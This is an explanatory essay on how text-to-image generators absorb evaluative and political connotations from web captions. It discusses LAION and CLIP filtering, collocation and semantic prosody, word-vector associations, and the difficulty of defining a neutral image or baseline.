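# How text-to-image models absorb political and evaluative connotations from web captions

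## How image generators learn from captioned web images

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, OpenAI's DALL-E and Google's Imagen. Developers train these models on hundreds of millions of images from the web, each paired with a piece of text, and the model learns from the pairs which visual features go with which words. Hardly anyone wrote the text to train a model, and it expresses attitudes as well as describing images. Those attitudes can affect the pictures a model produces even when the prompt expresses none.

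In 2023 the Washington Post gave Stable Diffusion XL the prompt "Toys in Iraq". The pictures showed toy soldiers with guns in a war-torn landscape, although the prompt didn't mention war. The photography site PetaPixel then tried the same prompt on Midjourney and got much the same result (*Which AI Image Generator is The Most Biased?*, 2023).

Linguists distinguish a word's denotation, what it refers to, from its connotation, the attitudes and associations it also carries. "Thrifty" and "stingy" can denote the same habit with money, but only "thrifty" is a compliment. "Iraq" denotes a country, and for many English-speaking readers it connotes war. The pictures get the denotation right, since they contain toys and the place could be Iraq, so they would pass a check of whether they fit the prompt. The problem is that the models produced guns and ruins when a child in Iraq might play with many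 other things, in many other places.

### Alt text and the people who write it

The text in these pairs usually comes from the code of the web page, where the HTML tag that displays an image can include alt text, words that stand in for the image when a browser cannot show it. Screen readers, which read pages aloud to people with impaired vision, may speak the alt text in place of the picture. Search engines may use it to index a page without analysing the image itself, as Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) explain in *LAION-5B*, the paper that introduced the largest public collection of such pairs at the time. These two uses call for different words, because a blind reader needs to know what the picture shows and a shop owner who wants to rank high in search results needs the terms that shoppers type.

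*Models All The Way Down*, by Buschek and Thorp, traces the sources of the image-text pairs in LAION-5B. Fewer than 40% of images on the web have any alt text, so sites that routinely supply it make up a large share of the dataset. Pinterest accounts for nearly 155 million pairs, because it uses alt text for its visible captions and its users learned to write it. Another 140 million come from the shopping platform Shopify, whose merchants often write alt text to improve their search rankings. One typical pair attaches the words "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear" to a product photograph. SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations, contributes 72 million pairs, and it appears to generate the alt text automatically from the words on the slides, without anyone describing the image.

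Buschek and Thorp conclude from this that the collection reflects the world as search engines represent it more than as people see it. The three sites supply only about 6% of the pairs, so the counts alone cannot support a claim about the whole collection. But shops, newspapers, political campaigns and anyone else who wants a published picture to be found have the same motive to choose words that attract viewers.

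### From a crawl to a caption corpus

A caption corpus is a large collection of images paired with text. The best-studied ones come from LAION, a German non-profit that started from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web whose recent snapshots each cover around 3 billion pages. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) built the first large release, *LAION-400M*, by extracting every image tag that had alt text and downloading the images. They removed duplicates and dropped pairs with text shorter than five characters or images smaller than 5 kilobytes. Many of the remaining images had unrelated text, so they used CLIP to filter these out.

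CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. It has two halves, one for images and one for text, and each half turns its input into a list of numbers, an embedding. The lists have the same length, so a program can compare them directly. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u is the embedding of the image and v the embedding of the text. The value is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real pairs score far below 1. Buschek and Thorp found only 22,645 pairs above 0.5 in all of LAION-5B. The LAION-400M team chose a cut-off of 0.3 after inspecting examples, discarded every pair below it, and kept 413 million.

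LAION-5B used the same method on a larger scale. The team added a language detector and set the CLIP cut-off at 0.28 for English text and 0.26 for everything else. The cut-off removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates, leaving 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion have English text. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that the later DataComp project followed the same sequence but also ran classifiers for toxic content before the CLIP step.

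Raising the minimum score by just 0.01 would have removed more than 937 million pairs from LAION-5B, about 16% of the total. The score depends on the image as well as the text, so Buschek and Thorp go too far when they say that what the images contain has no bearing on which ones stay. But nobody knows very well what the score rewards. For example, the highest scores tend to go to images that have the alt text printed in them. CLIP learned what to score highly from about 400 million pairs that OpenAI has never released, so LAION's filter reflects patterns in a dataset that outsiders cannot examine. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI collected those pairs by searching for text that matched roughly 500,000 queries and taking up to 20,000 pairs for each.

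There is some evidence that CLIP's scores also reflect connotations. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) used CLIP and two other models to score how well generated pictures of people from 206 nationalities doing everyday activities matched their prompts. Pictures with traditional dress scored higher when the prompt named the country, but this advantage weakened or reversed when the country name was removed. The models thus counted traditional dress towards the match with a nationality, though the prompts had not asked for it. The study scored generated pictures rather than web pairs, so it suggests but does not establish that LAION's CLIP-based filter kept too many stereotyped images.

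LAION also released subsets of images selected because a separate model predicted that people would find them attractive. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained on one of these subsets alongside the broader English set. The predictor was trained partly on ratings from a photography contest site and partly on ratings by users of early image generators. Buschek and Thorp found that 41 of the contest site's 50 most active reviewers give a location, and that 95% of those 41 live in the United States, Canada or Europe. The taste of a small group therefore helped determine which images were selected as attractive.

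### The parts of a generator

A conventional generator has two trained parts and a source of randomness. In a simplified form of the notation that Park, An and colleagues (2025) use in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, it works like this:

e = f(u)  
x = g(e, ε)

The text encoder f turns the prompt u into an embedding e, which is a list of numbers. The image generator g then produces the picture x from e and random noise ε.

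Early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder, while other systems use T5, a language model that Google trained on text alone. Unlike T5, CLIP has already learned from captioned images before the image generator is trained. If "Iraq" often accompanied photographs of soldiers in CLIP's training data, the word's embedding may already reflect that association.

Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, developers add noise to images, and the model learns to predict that noise using the caption as a guide. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, and the prompt's embedding influences every step.

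A three-word prompt leaves nearly everything unspecified, including the sort of toy, the light and the street in the background. A writer can omit these details, but every part of an image has to show something, so the model fills the gaps with whatever its training has made likely for similar words. An association that is only implicit in a sentence may therefore appear in the image as a visible object.

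Each picture depends partly on the random noise the model starts from, so one prompt can produce many different pictures. A claim that a model "draws Iraq as a war zone" is about the whole distribution of those pictures, and testing it takes many samples. Park and colleagues, for instance, made ten images for each of 1,024 prompts, or 10,240 per model. The "Toys in Iraq" pictures show that two models can produce such images, but there are too few of them to show how often.

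### How recent systems differ

Several newer systems, including Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and SANA1.5, replace the older kind of encoder with a large language model. The language model processes the user's prompt together with a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer on how to interpret and enrich what users type. The first line of the notation becomes e = f(u; s), where s is the system prompt.

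The richer encoder helps a generator follow complicated requests, but it also adds its own associations. Park and colleagues compared four systems of this kind with four that lack a language model, and found a stronger skew in gender, age, ethnicity and appearance when the prompt did not specify them. The two groups differ in more than the encoder, including their training data, so the comparison does not show where the extra skew comes from. A second test is more informative because it does not involve the image generator. The researchers encoded plain occupation prompts such as "A botanist" with and without the system prompt. The embeddings had weaker associations with gender without it, so this difference arises entirely in the encoder.

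Commercial services often add prompt revision, in which a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the system generates the image. Unlike an encoder, which outputs numbers, this step outputs readable text. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) note in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* that users typically cannot switch the step off and that web interfaces do not show the rewritten prompt, although the programming interfaces do.

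Many developers now train image generators partly on captions that another model generated from the images, a practice known as recaptioning. OpenAI relied on it heavily for DALL-E 3. Image generators trained this way may have learned from only part of the original web text.

### Why the causal evidence comes from older models

Researchers need to be able to count captions to trace a pattern in the pictures back to them, and LAION makes that possible. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in that corpus by perceived gender and by race or ethnicity, then compared the counts with the behaviour of CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on it. Direct co-occurrence in the data accounted for 60–70% of the gender bias in the models. This is a statistical fit. Retraining a model on altered captions would be a stricter test, but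 it would also require access to the data.

The companies behind the leading systems of 2025 and 2026 do not publish their training data. *The elephant in the room* (Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, 2024), a commentary on AI images in global health, calls the methods and datasets of image generators "notoriously opaque". Anyone can download and run FLUX.2 or Qwen-Image, and this kind of access allowed Park and colleagues to look inside such models, but the images and captions used to train them are not public. Even LAION becomes less complete over time, because it distributes links rather than images and some links stop working. About 9% of LAION-400M was already unavailable when Girrbach and colleagues collected their copy in September 2022.

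The later stages of a closed system are easier to study because they can be tested without access to the training data. Urman and colleagues took prompts that OpenAI's GPT-Image had rewritten and gave both the original and rewritten versions to two image models that have no revision step. With every other setting held constant, a consistent difference between the two sets of pictures must come from the rewriting. For current products, there is therefore direct evidence about prompt revision but very little about captions. The LAION studies can show how captions shape pictures in models of that generation, but they can't be used to measure the size of the effect in a 2026 system with a different encoder and partly machine-written captions.

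A connotation can enter at four places, and a different experiment isolates each one:

- The caption, where people who wrote about a subject attached an attitude to it. The test is to change the captions, retrain the model and compare.
- The text encoder, which may place a neutral word close to a charged one before any drawing starts. Researchers can compare embeddings directly, or alter the system prompt and leave the user's words alone.
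- The image model, which has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves open. Here the test is to hold the embedding fixed and look at many samples.
- Prompt revision, which can write an association into the request in plain words. Comparing pictures from the original and the rewritten prompt, on an image model with no revision step, exposes it.

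## Collocation and semantic prosody: how neutral words acquire an attitude

Captions can teach a model an attitude even when no single caption looks slanted. A news agency that labels a photograph "Clashes in Baghdad, Iraq" is only reporting what happened and where. But if thousands of captions put "Iraq" next to words for violence, a model trained on them will learn to associate Iraq with violence. Linguists described the same effect in ordinary text decades before text-to-image models existed, and developed ways to measure it.

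### Measuring collocation

Collocation is the tendency of two words to occur together more often than chance predicts. "Crystal" and "clear" collocate, and so do "peanut butter" and "jelly". A raw count of joint occurrences is not enough to show this, because a common word like "the" turns up beside almost everything. The usual remedy is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares the joint occurrences with the number that chance would produce:

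PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x) is the share of captions that contain the word x, p(y) is the share that contain y, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both. If the two words occur independently, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. Each doubling of the ratio adds one bit to the PMI, and a negative value means the words occur together less often than expected by chance.

In an invented corpus of 1,000,000 captions, a particular word appears in 1,000 captions, and 50,000 captions contain a negative word such as "dead" or "ruined". If the two were unrelated, about 5% of the first word's captions, or 50, would contain a negative word. If 200 do, the ratio of observed to expected captions is 4, and the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂(4) = 2 bits. Even so, 800 of the word's 1,000 captions contain no negative word, and a person who read a few dozen of them might not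 notice a pattern.

PMI overrates rare pairs. A misspelt word might occur only once in the same corpus, in a caption that happens to contain a negative word. Only 0.05 joint occurrences would be expected by chance, so the ratio of observed to expected is 20 and the PMI is 4.3 bits, more than twice the score of the word with 200 joint occurrences. About one in twenty words that occur only once would get this score by luck, and web captions contain many typos, usernames and product codes.

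The log-likelihood ratio, which Ted Dunning proposed for this purpose in 1993, measures how much evidence there is that two words are associated at all. It sorts the captions into four groups (both words, only the first, only the second, neither) and compares the observed number in each, O, with the number expected by chance, E:

G² = 2 Σ O ln(O / E)

The word with 200 joint occurrences has a G² of about 280, and the misspelling has a G² of about 6. But G² grows with the corpus, so twice as many captions in the same proportions would double it, while the PMI would stay at 2 bits. In a corpus of billions of captions, even a weak association can have a very large G². It makes sense to use PMI to measure the strength of an association, and G² or a minimum count to decide whether to believe it.

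### From collocation to semantic prosody

In the 1980s John Sinclair, a British linguist who studied English using large computer collections of text, noticed that the things that "set in" are mostly bad, such as rot, decay, malaise and despair. The dictionary meaning of the phrase, to begin and seem likely to continue, is neutral. Bill Louw, who worked with Sinclair, named this pattern semantic prosody in a 1993 paper and described it as "a consistent aura of meaning" that a word or phrase takes on from its collocates. Philip reports in *Why prosodies aren’t always present* that Louw regrets how often people repeat this description, because it encouraged them to reduce prosody to a positive or negative charge.

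The standard example is "cause". *Semantic prosody* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2023) lists the words that most often follow it in a large corpus of web English, including "problems", "death", "damage", "harm", "pain" and "cancer". Although people mostly encounter "cause" in negative contexts, they rated the word close to neutral, with an average of 5.13 on a scale from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant).

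Hauser and Schwarz searched a list of 13,772 words for those whose collocates were, on average, clearly pleasant or unpleasant and clearly different in pleasantness from the word itself. They found 307, or about 2%, which they call a rough estimate. The search covered only pleasantness, but words can also pick up other associations from their collocates. For example, "Black" as a racial label often occurs with discrimination, while "African American" often occurs with equality. In a study they cite, people concerned with equality gave more to organisations with "African American" in the name, and people concerned with discrimination gave more to those with "Black".

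The verb "soothe" helps to distinguish semantic prosody from semantic preference, connotation and sentiment. It mostly occurs with words for pain and other unpleasant things. Linguists call the tendency to occur with words of one kind semantic preference, and the kind need not be good or bad. "Large", for instance, tends to occur with words for quantities and sizes. "Soothe" itself has a pleasant connotation. Sentiment usually refers to the attitude of a whole statement or text, so "nothing soothed the pain" is negative and "the music soothed the baby" is positive.

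Software that measures sentiment often looks up each word in a dictionary of positive and negative words, a method that misses prosody. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, which many psychologists use, classifies "cause" as a thinking word and gives it no positive or negative value. Hauser and Schwarz contrast it with a lexicon built by counting how often each word appeared in tweets with positive or negative emoticons, where "cause" appeared far more often with negative ones. Researchers who measure attitudes in captions must also choose between a dictionary's categories and counts of how words are used.

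Whether "soothe" has a negative prosody depends on the definition. If prosody is just the average value of a word's collocates, then it does. Bednarek (2008), in *Semantic preference and semantic prosody re-examined*, thinks this usage confuses two things. She would call the pattern in the counts a negative semantic preference and keep "prosody" for the attitude a word expresses, which for "soothe" is probably positive. In Sinclair's later, broader definition, the prosody of a phrase is the reason a speaker chooses it. In this sense "the naked eye" has a prosody of difficulty, since people tend to use it of things that are hard to see, and "my place", meaning home, has one of informal invitation. Philip defends this definition and uses "semantic association" for the positive or negative colouring.

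A phrase does much more than carry an evaluative colouring, but the colouring is the part that a program can estimate across millions of captions and that psychologists have tested most.

### Does the attitude belong to the word or to its contexts?

Louw (2010) maintains that people can detect a semantic prosody only by analysing a corpus, not by intuition. Bednarek points out that if speakers cannot tell that a word has a negative connotation, it is hard to see what besides corpus counts could confirm that it does. The counts show only that "cause" occurs near bad things, not that the word itself has become negative.

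Whitsitt criticised the concept in 2005, after finding at least three different definitions of it in use, and judged Louw's arguments unconvincing. The strongest counterexamples are verbs such as "alleviate", "heal", "relieve" and "soothe". They habitually occur with words for suffering, so if collocates alone determined a word's connotations, these verbs would be among the most negative in English. Alan Partington, who has written several studies of prosody, had already conceded in a footnote that a word that stands in opposition to its collocates does not take on their value. This exception does not apply to "cause", because causing harm is not opposed to harm. But it means that a linguist has to know what a word means before inferring an attitude from its collocates.

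Words may still absorb an attitude over time. Michael Stubbs suggested in 1995 that "cause" was close to being negative even out of context. Russnes (2024) studied English texts from several centuries and found that changes in prosody coincided with new senses appearing, possibly because a persistent prosody had carried over into the meaning. The colouring would then be a matter of degree, and different words could be at different stages. The dispute remains unresolved, and Stewart's *Semantic Prosody*, the first book on the subject, leaves open whether the concept holds up in theory.

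Bednarek reports Kieran O'Halloran's finding that the verb "erupted" has a positive prosody in sports reports and a negative one in hard news. A crowd erupts when its team scores, and fighting erupts in a city. This suggests that the attitude depends on the kind of report rather than on the word alone. The phrase "responsibility for" also varies with context. In a general corpus, the words that follow it include "recent bombings", "the killing" and "the kidnapping", while in a corpus of business English they include "budgets", "the product" and "outcomes". The attitude can also belong to a person in the text. In a sentence that Susan Hunston analysed, a careers teacher tried to "condemn" a young woman to a life of nursery nursing. Many people would be content with that life, so the verb implies only that she would not be.

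These cases suggest that a word does not have one fixed prosody, and they make averages hard to interpret. An average over sports and hard news would describe neither, and it would change with the mix of the two. "Erupted" would look grim in a corpus with ten news reports for every sports report and cheerful in one with the opposite ratio, even if journalists wrote the same way in both. A word's prosody in a caption corpus therefore depends partly on which websites supplied the captions.

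It is also hard to decide what counts as negative. Dilts and Newman (2006), in *A note on quantifying “good” and “bad” prosodies*, observe that the researcher usually judges whether a context is positive or negative. This hardly matters for "rot" and "despair", but it does for political words. Stubbs argued that "intellectuals" often has negative connotations because it occurs with words like "activists", "leftist", "liberal" and "students", which he thought many circles would view negatively. Bednarek replies that other readers would view the same words positively, and notes that "dissident" can be admiring for someone in a dictatorship and disapproving for someone in the United States. The score of 2 bits in the invented corpus above depended on a list of negative words, and two people with different politics might draw up different lists. For contested subjects, it is safer to report the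 collocates themselves before scoring them as good or bad.

### What readers do with a word's usual company

Psychologists can test whether prosody affects readers without settling where it resides. Hauser and Schwarz took pairs of near-synonyms in which only one word had a clear prosody, and swapped them in otherwise identical sentences. Their review gives these results:

| Sentence, with the two wordings | What participants judged | Word with a prosody | Synonym |
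|---|---|---|---|
| A substance "causes" or "produces" an invented bodily effect (405 people) | Share who thought the effect was bad | 72.9% | 48.5% |
| A politician's law "caused" or "produced" additional work for middle-class families (601 people) | How the families feel about the law, from 1 to 7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| The same sentence | The politician's chance of re-election, from 1 to 7 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
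| A man came back "utterly" or "totally" changed (651 people) | Combined impression of him and the change, standardised | −0.10 | 0.11 |
| A bank will "lend" or "loan" more than money (607 people) | Liking for the slogan, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 2.99 |

The effects vary greatly in size. In the medical sentence, participants could judge only by the verb, because the effect, "endocrination", does not exist. The sentence about the politician's law shows the largest shift, but "additional work" is ambiguous, since it sounds like jobs when a law "produces" it and like a burden when a law "causes" it. The verb may therefore have changed what readers thought had happened as well as how they felt about it. The difference is only about a fifth of a point for the bank slogan, which is easier to understand.

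The comparison between "utterly" and "totally" has a different weakness. Hauser and Schwarz treat "totally" as a word without a prosody, whereas Bednarek lists it with "utterly" among words that have negative collocates. If she is right, the experiment compared two negative words and probably understates the effect. Either way, specialists disagree about which words are neutral enough to serve as controls.

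Hauser and Schwarz also studied a decision closer to everyday life by showing dating profiles to single heterosexual women. The women expressed more interest in men whose profiles contained words with a positive prosody than in men whose profiles contained neutral synonyms. Words with a negative prosody reduced their interest.

Such results have two possible explanations. Readers may reason that a writer would not have chosen "caused" unless something bad had happened, or the word may simply bring bad things to mind. To separate these, Hauser and Schwarz showed students a verb for a fifth of a second and then asked them to sort a word as positive or negative as fast as they could. The students sorted negative words faster after verbs such as "cause" and positive words faster after verbs such as "restore". Control verbs with similar pleasantness ratings but no prosody did not produce this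 pattern. A second experiment found the same effect with pictures, including kittens, snakes and crying children, in place of the words to be sorted. Participants had no writer's word choice to interpret, so the association seems to work without much reasoning about intentions.

The four verbs with negative collocates in these experiments included "ease". Bednarek groups it with "soothe" as a verb that occurs with unpleasant words but expresses something pleasant. The published comparison pools the four verbs, so it cannot show whether "ease" alone makes people quicker to recognise bad things. A separate result for verbs of relief would test Whitsitt's objection directly. The experiments also used existing words, and the researchers could not control where the students had met them. Something other than collocation could therefore explain the results, although the neutral ratings make it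 unlikely that the students simply disliked the words.

People may also react differently to the same word. Hauser and Schwarz note that scientists may often use "cause" in contexts that are not negative, and that people who learn English as a second language have encountered its words in different contexts from native speakers. A doctor who promises that a pill will "cause" some benefit may therefore sound less encouraging to a patient than intended.

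### How word vectors inherit the statistic

A program that learns from text alone can learn about a word only from the words around it. Word2vec, a method that Google researchers published in 2013, gives each word a vector, a list of numbers like the embeddings that CLIP produces. In its most common form, word2vec goes through a text and adjusts the vectors of each word w and each nearby word c to increase their dot product, w · c. For each pair, it also draws k words at random and decreases their dot products with w.

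Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg worked out in 2014 where these two adjustments balance. Write #(w, c) for the number of times w and c occur together, #(w) and #(c) for their separate counts, and N for the total number of pairs. The increases are weighted by #(w, c), and the decreases by k #(w) #(c) / N, which is k times the number of joint occurrences that chance predicts. They cancel when

w · c = ln [ #(w, c) N / (#(w) #(c)) ] − ln k

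The first term is the PMI of the two words, with a natural logarithm in place of log₂. If k is 5, a pair that occurs as often as chance predicts gets a dot product of −1.61, and a pair that occurs four times as often gets −0.22. The equation holds exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions to fit every pair. In practice they have a few hundred, so the fit is closer for some pairs than for others. Collocation alone is still enough to place the vector of "cause" near that of "harm", without anyone telling the program that "harm" is bad.

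In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced a way to test vectors for such associations. It compares a word w with a set A of pleasant words and a set B of unpleasant ones:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive score means the word is closer to the pleasant set. The test is modelled on the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort words into paired categories, and its results showed similar patterns. Names of flowers scored more pleasant than names of insects, and European American names more pleasant than African American names. The vectors came from text in Common Crawl, the same web archive that LAION later searched for images.

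People like flowers more than insects, so the flower result could reflect what writers think as much as how words combine. "Cause" is a clearer case because people rate it as neutral. Hauser and Schwarz report that word vectors capture its association with negative words. They used word2vec vectors trained on Google News, 25 pleasant words such as "freedom" and "love", and 25 unpleasant ones such as "filth" and "death". On a standardised scale, "cause" scored −1.05 and "restore" 0.44, while 1,000 random words averaged 0.01. The evidence for positive prosody is weaker, because the two groups of control verbs, which had no clear prosody in the collocate counts, averaged 0.28 and 0.39. A verb can evidently score moderately positive without having a positive prosody, so it makes sense to check the collocates as well as the vectors.

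### When the company is pictures

For image generators, which learn from pictures as well as words, y in the PMI formula can be something visible, such as a soldier, a smile or a flag. Then p(x, y) is the share of image-caption pairs in which the caption contains the word x and the image shows y. Researchers have computed PMI on LAION, and CLIP's training method is closely related to PMI mathematically. But pictures differ from words in ways that affect what a model can learn.

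A word can acquire negative associations from images even when its captions contain no negative words. The caption "Baghdad, 2004" is neutral, but pairing it with a photograph of a burning car associates the city with the fire. A study of the captions alone would miss this, so it can underestimate how negative a word's associations are. The strongest associations may be ones that caption writers left out because the picture already showed them.

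Pictures also weaken the exception for verbs like "soothe". Whitsitt's counterexamples work because readers understand how a verb relates to the words around it, and a photograph often shows only one side of that relation. The photograph beside the words "famine relief" may well show a hungry child, because hunger is easier to photograph than its absence. A reader knows that famine relief is the opposite of famine, but a model that matches the words with what is visible could learn to associate relief with hunger.

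A reader of "The crowd erupted" can wait for the next sentence to learn whether people cheered or fought, but an image generator given only those three words has to draw one or the other. Which one it draws may depend on whether more of the training images captioned with "erupted" came from sports or hard news.

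## What makes an image loaded, and what a neutral one would be

Pictures of cheering fans and of a street fight would both fit the prompt "The crowd erupted". A generator that always draws the fight seems slanted, but calling it slanted requires some idea of what it should draw.

A loaded image expresses an evaluation or political stance that the prompt did not ask for. The same picture can therefore be loaded for one prompt and apt for another. A picture of a burning car is loaded if the prompt was "Baghdad", but not if it was "a riot in Baghdad". *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) gives the example of a generator that produces a portrait of a black woman for the prompt "an angry person", which may repeat the stereotype of the "angry black woman". Software that checks prompts and pictures separately would miss this,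 because the prompt and the portrait are each harmless on their own.

Loaded images overlap with stereotypes. A stereotype is a general belief about a group's members, and it may not praise or condemn anyone. A generator that gives every librarian glasses repeats a stereotype, but few people would take the glasses as an insult. A picture can also be loaded without generalising about a group. Film-makers sometimes place the camera low to make a person look powerful, and a portrait of a politician from that angle may flatter that one person.

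An unpleasant picture is not loaded if the unpleasantness is part of the subject. "Famine" means mass hunger, so a user who types the word has asked for hungry people. A partisan picture, such as a campaign poster for stricter border controls, is also not loaded if the user asked for it, but it would be if the prompt were only "a border".

### How a picture conveys an abstract word

Capitalism does not look like anything, so a generator can only draw things that people connect with it, such as a stock exchange, a shopping street or a factory. This is visual metonymy, in which a picture brings an idea to mind through associated objects. *A Computational Approach to Visual Metonymy* (Ghosh, Liu and Jiang, 2026) explains it using the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's theory of signs, which has three parts: the idea someone wants to convey (for example, an artist), the visible sign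 that stands for it (a canvas and brushes), and the thought the viewer forms on seeing the sign. A sentence usually contains one such substitution, as when "Hollywood" means the film industry, but a picture can contain several, as when a courtroom, a gown, a gavel and a shelf of law books all suggest a judge.

Ghosh and colleagues built an image generation system on this theory. A language model lists objects associated with a word and describes a scene that includes some of them, without using the word itself. Stable Diffusion 3.5 then draws the scene. Human judges looked at 1,000 of the pictures and decided that 84.3% conveyed the idea without showing it directly. When Stable Diffusion received only the word, the figure was 41.2%. The researchers used fairly abstract nouns because concrete objects, such as chairs, are hard to suggest without drawing them.

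The choice of objects in a picture can express an attitude toward its subject. One of the pictures for "age" shows an elderly man, an hourglass and a child in the sand, which suggest time passing. A row of pill bottles or a birthday table crowded with grandchildren would also suggest age, but with different attitudes toward it. The judges decided only whether a picture conveyed the word, so nobody knows how many of the successful pictures were flattering or unflattering.

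Vision-language models, which take both images and text, may be worse than people at judging what a picture conveys. Given a picture and four possible words, people picked the intended word 86.9% of the time, while the best of nine models picked it 65.9% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an audit that relies on such a model for this needs to check its answers against people's.

The French critic Roland Barthes studied the same effect in photographs. In one example, fresh produce conveys "Italianicity", a general idea of Italy. Barthes thought Italians would hardly notice it, because the idea was a French one. He also wrote that text can "anchor" a photograph by guiding viewers towards one of its possible meanings. A prompt can do this for a generated picture. Someone who typed "capitalism" will probably see a glass tower as a comment on capitalism, but on a hotel's website they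 would just see a building.

### The argument that no image is neutral

If even vegetables carry an idea of a country, it is tempting to conclude that neutral pictures are impossible. The argument has two premises:

1. A picture has to settle features that the prompt leaves open.
2. For a contested subject, some of those features carry a stance.
3. Therefore every picture of a contested subject takes a stance.

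An image usually has to settle details that its prompt leaves open. Even a fairly specific prompt, such as "a man counting money in a car", an example from Hutchinson and colleagues, doesn't specify the currency or much else. But an image can leave some details unsettled. Under a strategy the researchers call "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", a generator would draw a boss as a stick figure, blur the background or turn a person away from the viewer. Each of these hides something the prompt did not specify, but also adds something. An immigrant whose face is hidden has no visible ethnicity, but may look anonymous or furtive.

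*Media choice and audience perceptions* (Gasparyan and Sirotkina, 2025) supports the second premise with an analysis of 2,006 images that US news outlets posted with stories about migrant caravans from Central America. Left-leaning outlets used women and children more often than expected, and crowds less often. Right-leaning outlets did the reverse, and also used men, police and camps more often. Outlets in the centre had no clear pattern. The prompt "an immigrant" rules out a crowd but leaves open whether the person is a man, a woman or a child, and American editors choose differently among these depending on their politics.

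These are only tendencies, and a single picture may not follow them. In October 2018, when a large caravan set out, left-leaning outlets also relied heavily on pictures of crowds, perhaps simply because a crowd was what was there to photograph.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because a feature may carry a stance in some forms and not in others. The argument also needs the claim that no form is neutral. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) defend something close to this for language models, arguing that a moderate view is itself a political position and that declining to take a side helps whichever side is stronger. Their argument is convincing for answers to policy questions, where a moderate policy competes with the others, but less convincing for a picture of an immigrant buying bread. The picture recommends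 no policy, although someone could object that it makes immigration look ordinary.

The argument shows that any picture of a contested subject can be read as taking a side, but some pictures are much more likely to be read that way than others. Fisher and colleagues accept this, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

### Viewers who see different politics in the same picture

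How neutral an image seems also depends on the viewer. In *Decoding Visual Sentiment of Political Imagery*, Gasparyan and Sirotkina (2024) asked Americans to rate 816 images of immigration on scales from 1 to 7, and averaged the ratings of Democrats and Republicans separately. Based on these averages, Republicans saw 212 of the images as portraying their subjects negatively, while Democrats saw only 32 that way. Democrats saw the people in 303 images as harmless, compared with 109 for Republicans. The parties largely agreed on whether an image was accurate and on how vulnerable the people in it looked.

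Most images had average ratings in the middle of the scale among both Democrats (701 images) and Republicans (547). Most pictures of immigration may look fairly neutral to most people, but these averages can't show that, because an average of 4 can also come from one viewer who gives a 2 and another who gives a 6.

Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, combined these surveys with newer ones, totaling about 82,000 ratings by 5,575 US adults. To check that the party gaps were not just noise, Sirotkina randomly split the raters into two halves and measured the gap for each image in each half. The two measurements correlated at 0.74 for party, but only at 0.27 for age and 0.20 for gender. Some of the age groups were very small, which would weaken the correlation even if young and old people really disagreed. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) reports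 that labels for a set of American images differed significantly by gender as well as by political identity.

People can even disagree about what happened. In *They Saw a Protest*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues showed everyone the same video of a demonstration. Half the viewers believed it was a protest against abortion outside a clinic, and the other half a protest against the US military's "don't ask, don't tell" policy on gay service members. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see "They Saw a Protest"*, an account by one of the researchers, viewers whose values conflicted with the supposed cause were more likely to see threats and blocking. Viewers also differed over whether protesters had screamed in people's faces. Since the footage was the same, these differences came from the description and the viewers' own values.

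A description of an image as loaded is therefore incomplete unless it says for whom. An audit that averages all viewers' ratings into one score can label a picture neutral when it actually divides them. Scoring each group separately avoids this. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, however, and other countries are divided over different issues.

### Neutral sets and the baselines for judging them

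A generator might be neutral across many pictures even if each one leans one way, just as a fair coin lands on one side each time. In the strategy Hutchinson and colleagues call "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", a system asked for "a boss" returns a set of pictures showing varied people. This is a good reply to the argument against neutrality, but it has a practical limit, because a newspaper that needs one illustration will publish only one. It also requires deciding which possibilities belong in the set, and in what proportions.

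Those proportions are the neutral baseline, the distribution of images against which someone judges a generator's output. For a feature a and a prompt u, the slant is

slant(a, u) = p(a | u) − q(a | u)

where p is the share of generated images that have the feature and q is the share in the baseline. If 70% of the pictures for "an immigrant" show men and the baseline is 50%, the slant towards men is 20 percentage points. With a baseline of 70% it is zero, for exactly the same pictures.

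Researchers disagree about what q should be. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no single definition of fairness. In some studies, fairness means that every group appears equally often, and in others it means that the output matches real-world statistics.

Matching the world, which sounds like the most objective standard, still requires choosing which population to match. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system in which users can choose US proportions, global proportions or their own, and each choice gives a different target. Whether a model counts as biased also depends on how far it may deviate from the target. *INFELM* (2025) counts a model as biased if a group's share differs from the official figure by more than a fifth of that figure. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, the allowed range is 4% to 6%. A model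 that drew the group with a probability of exactly 5% would still miss that range in about half of all samples of 100 images.

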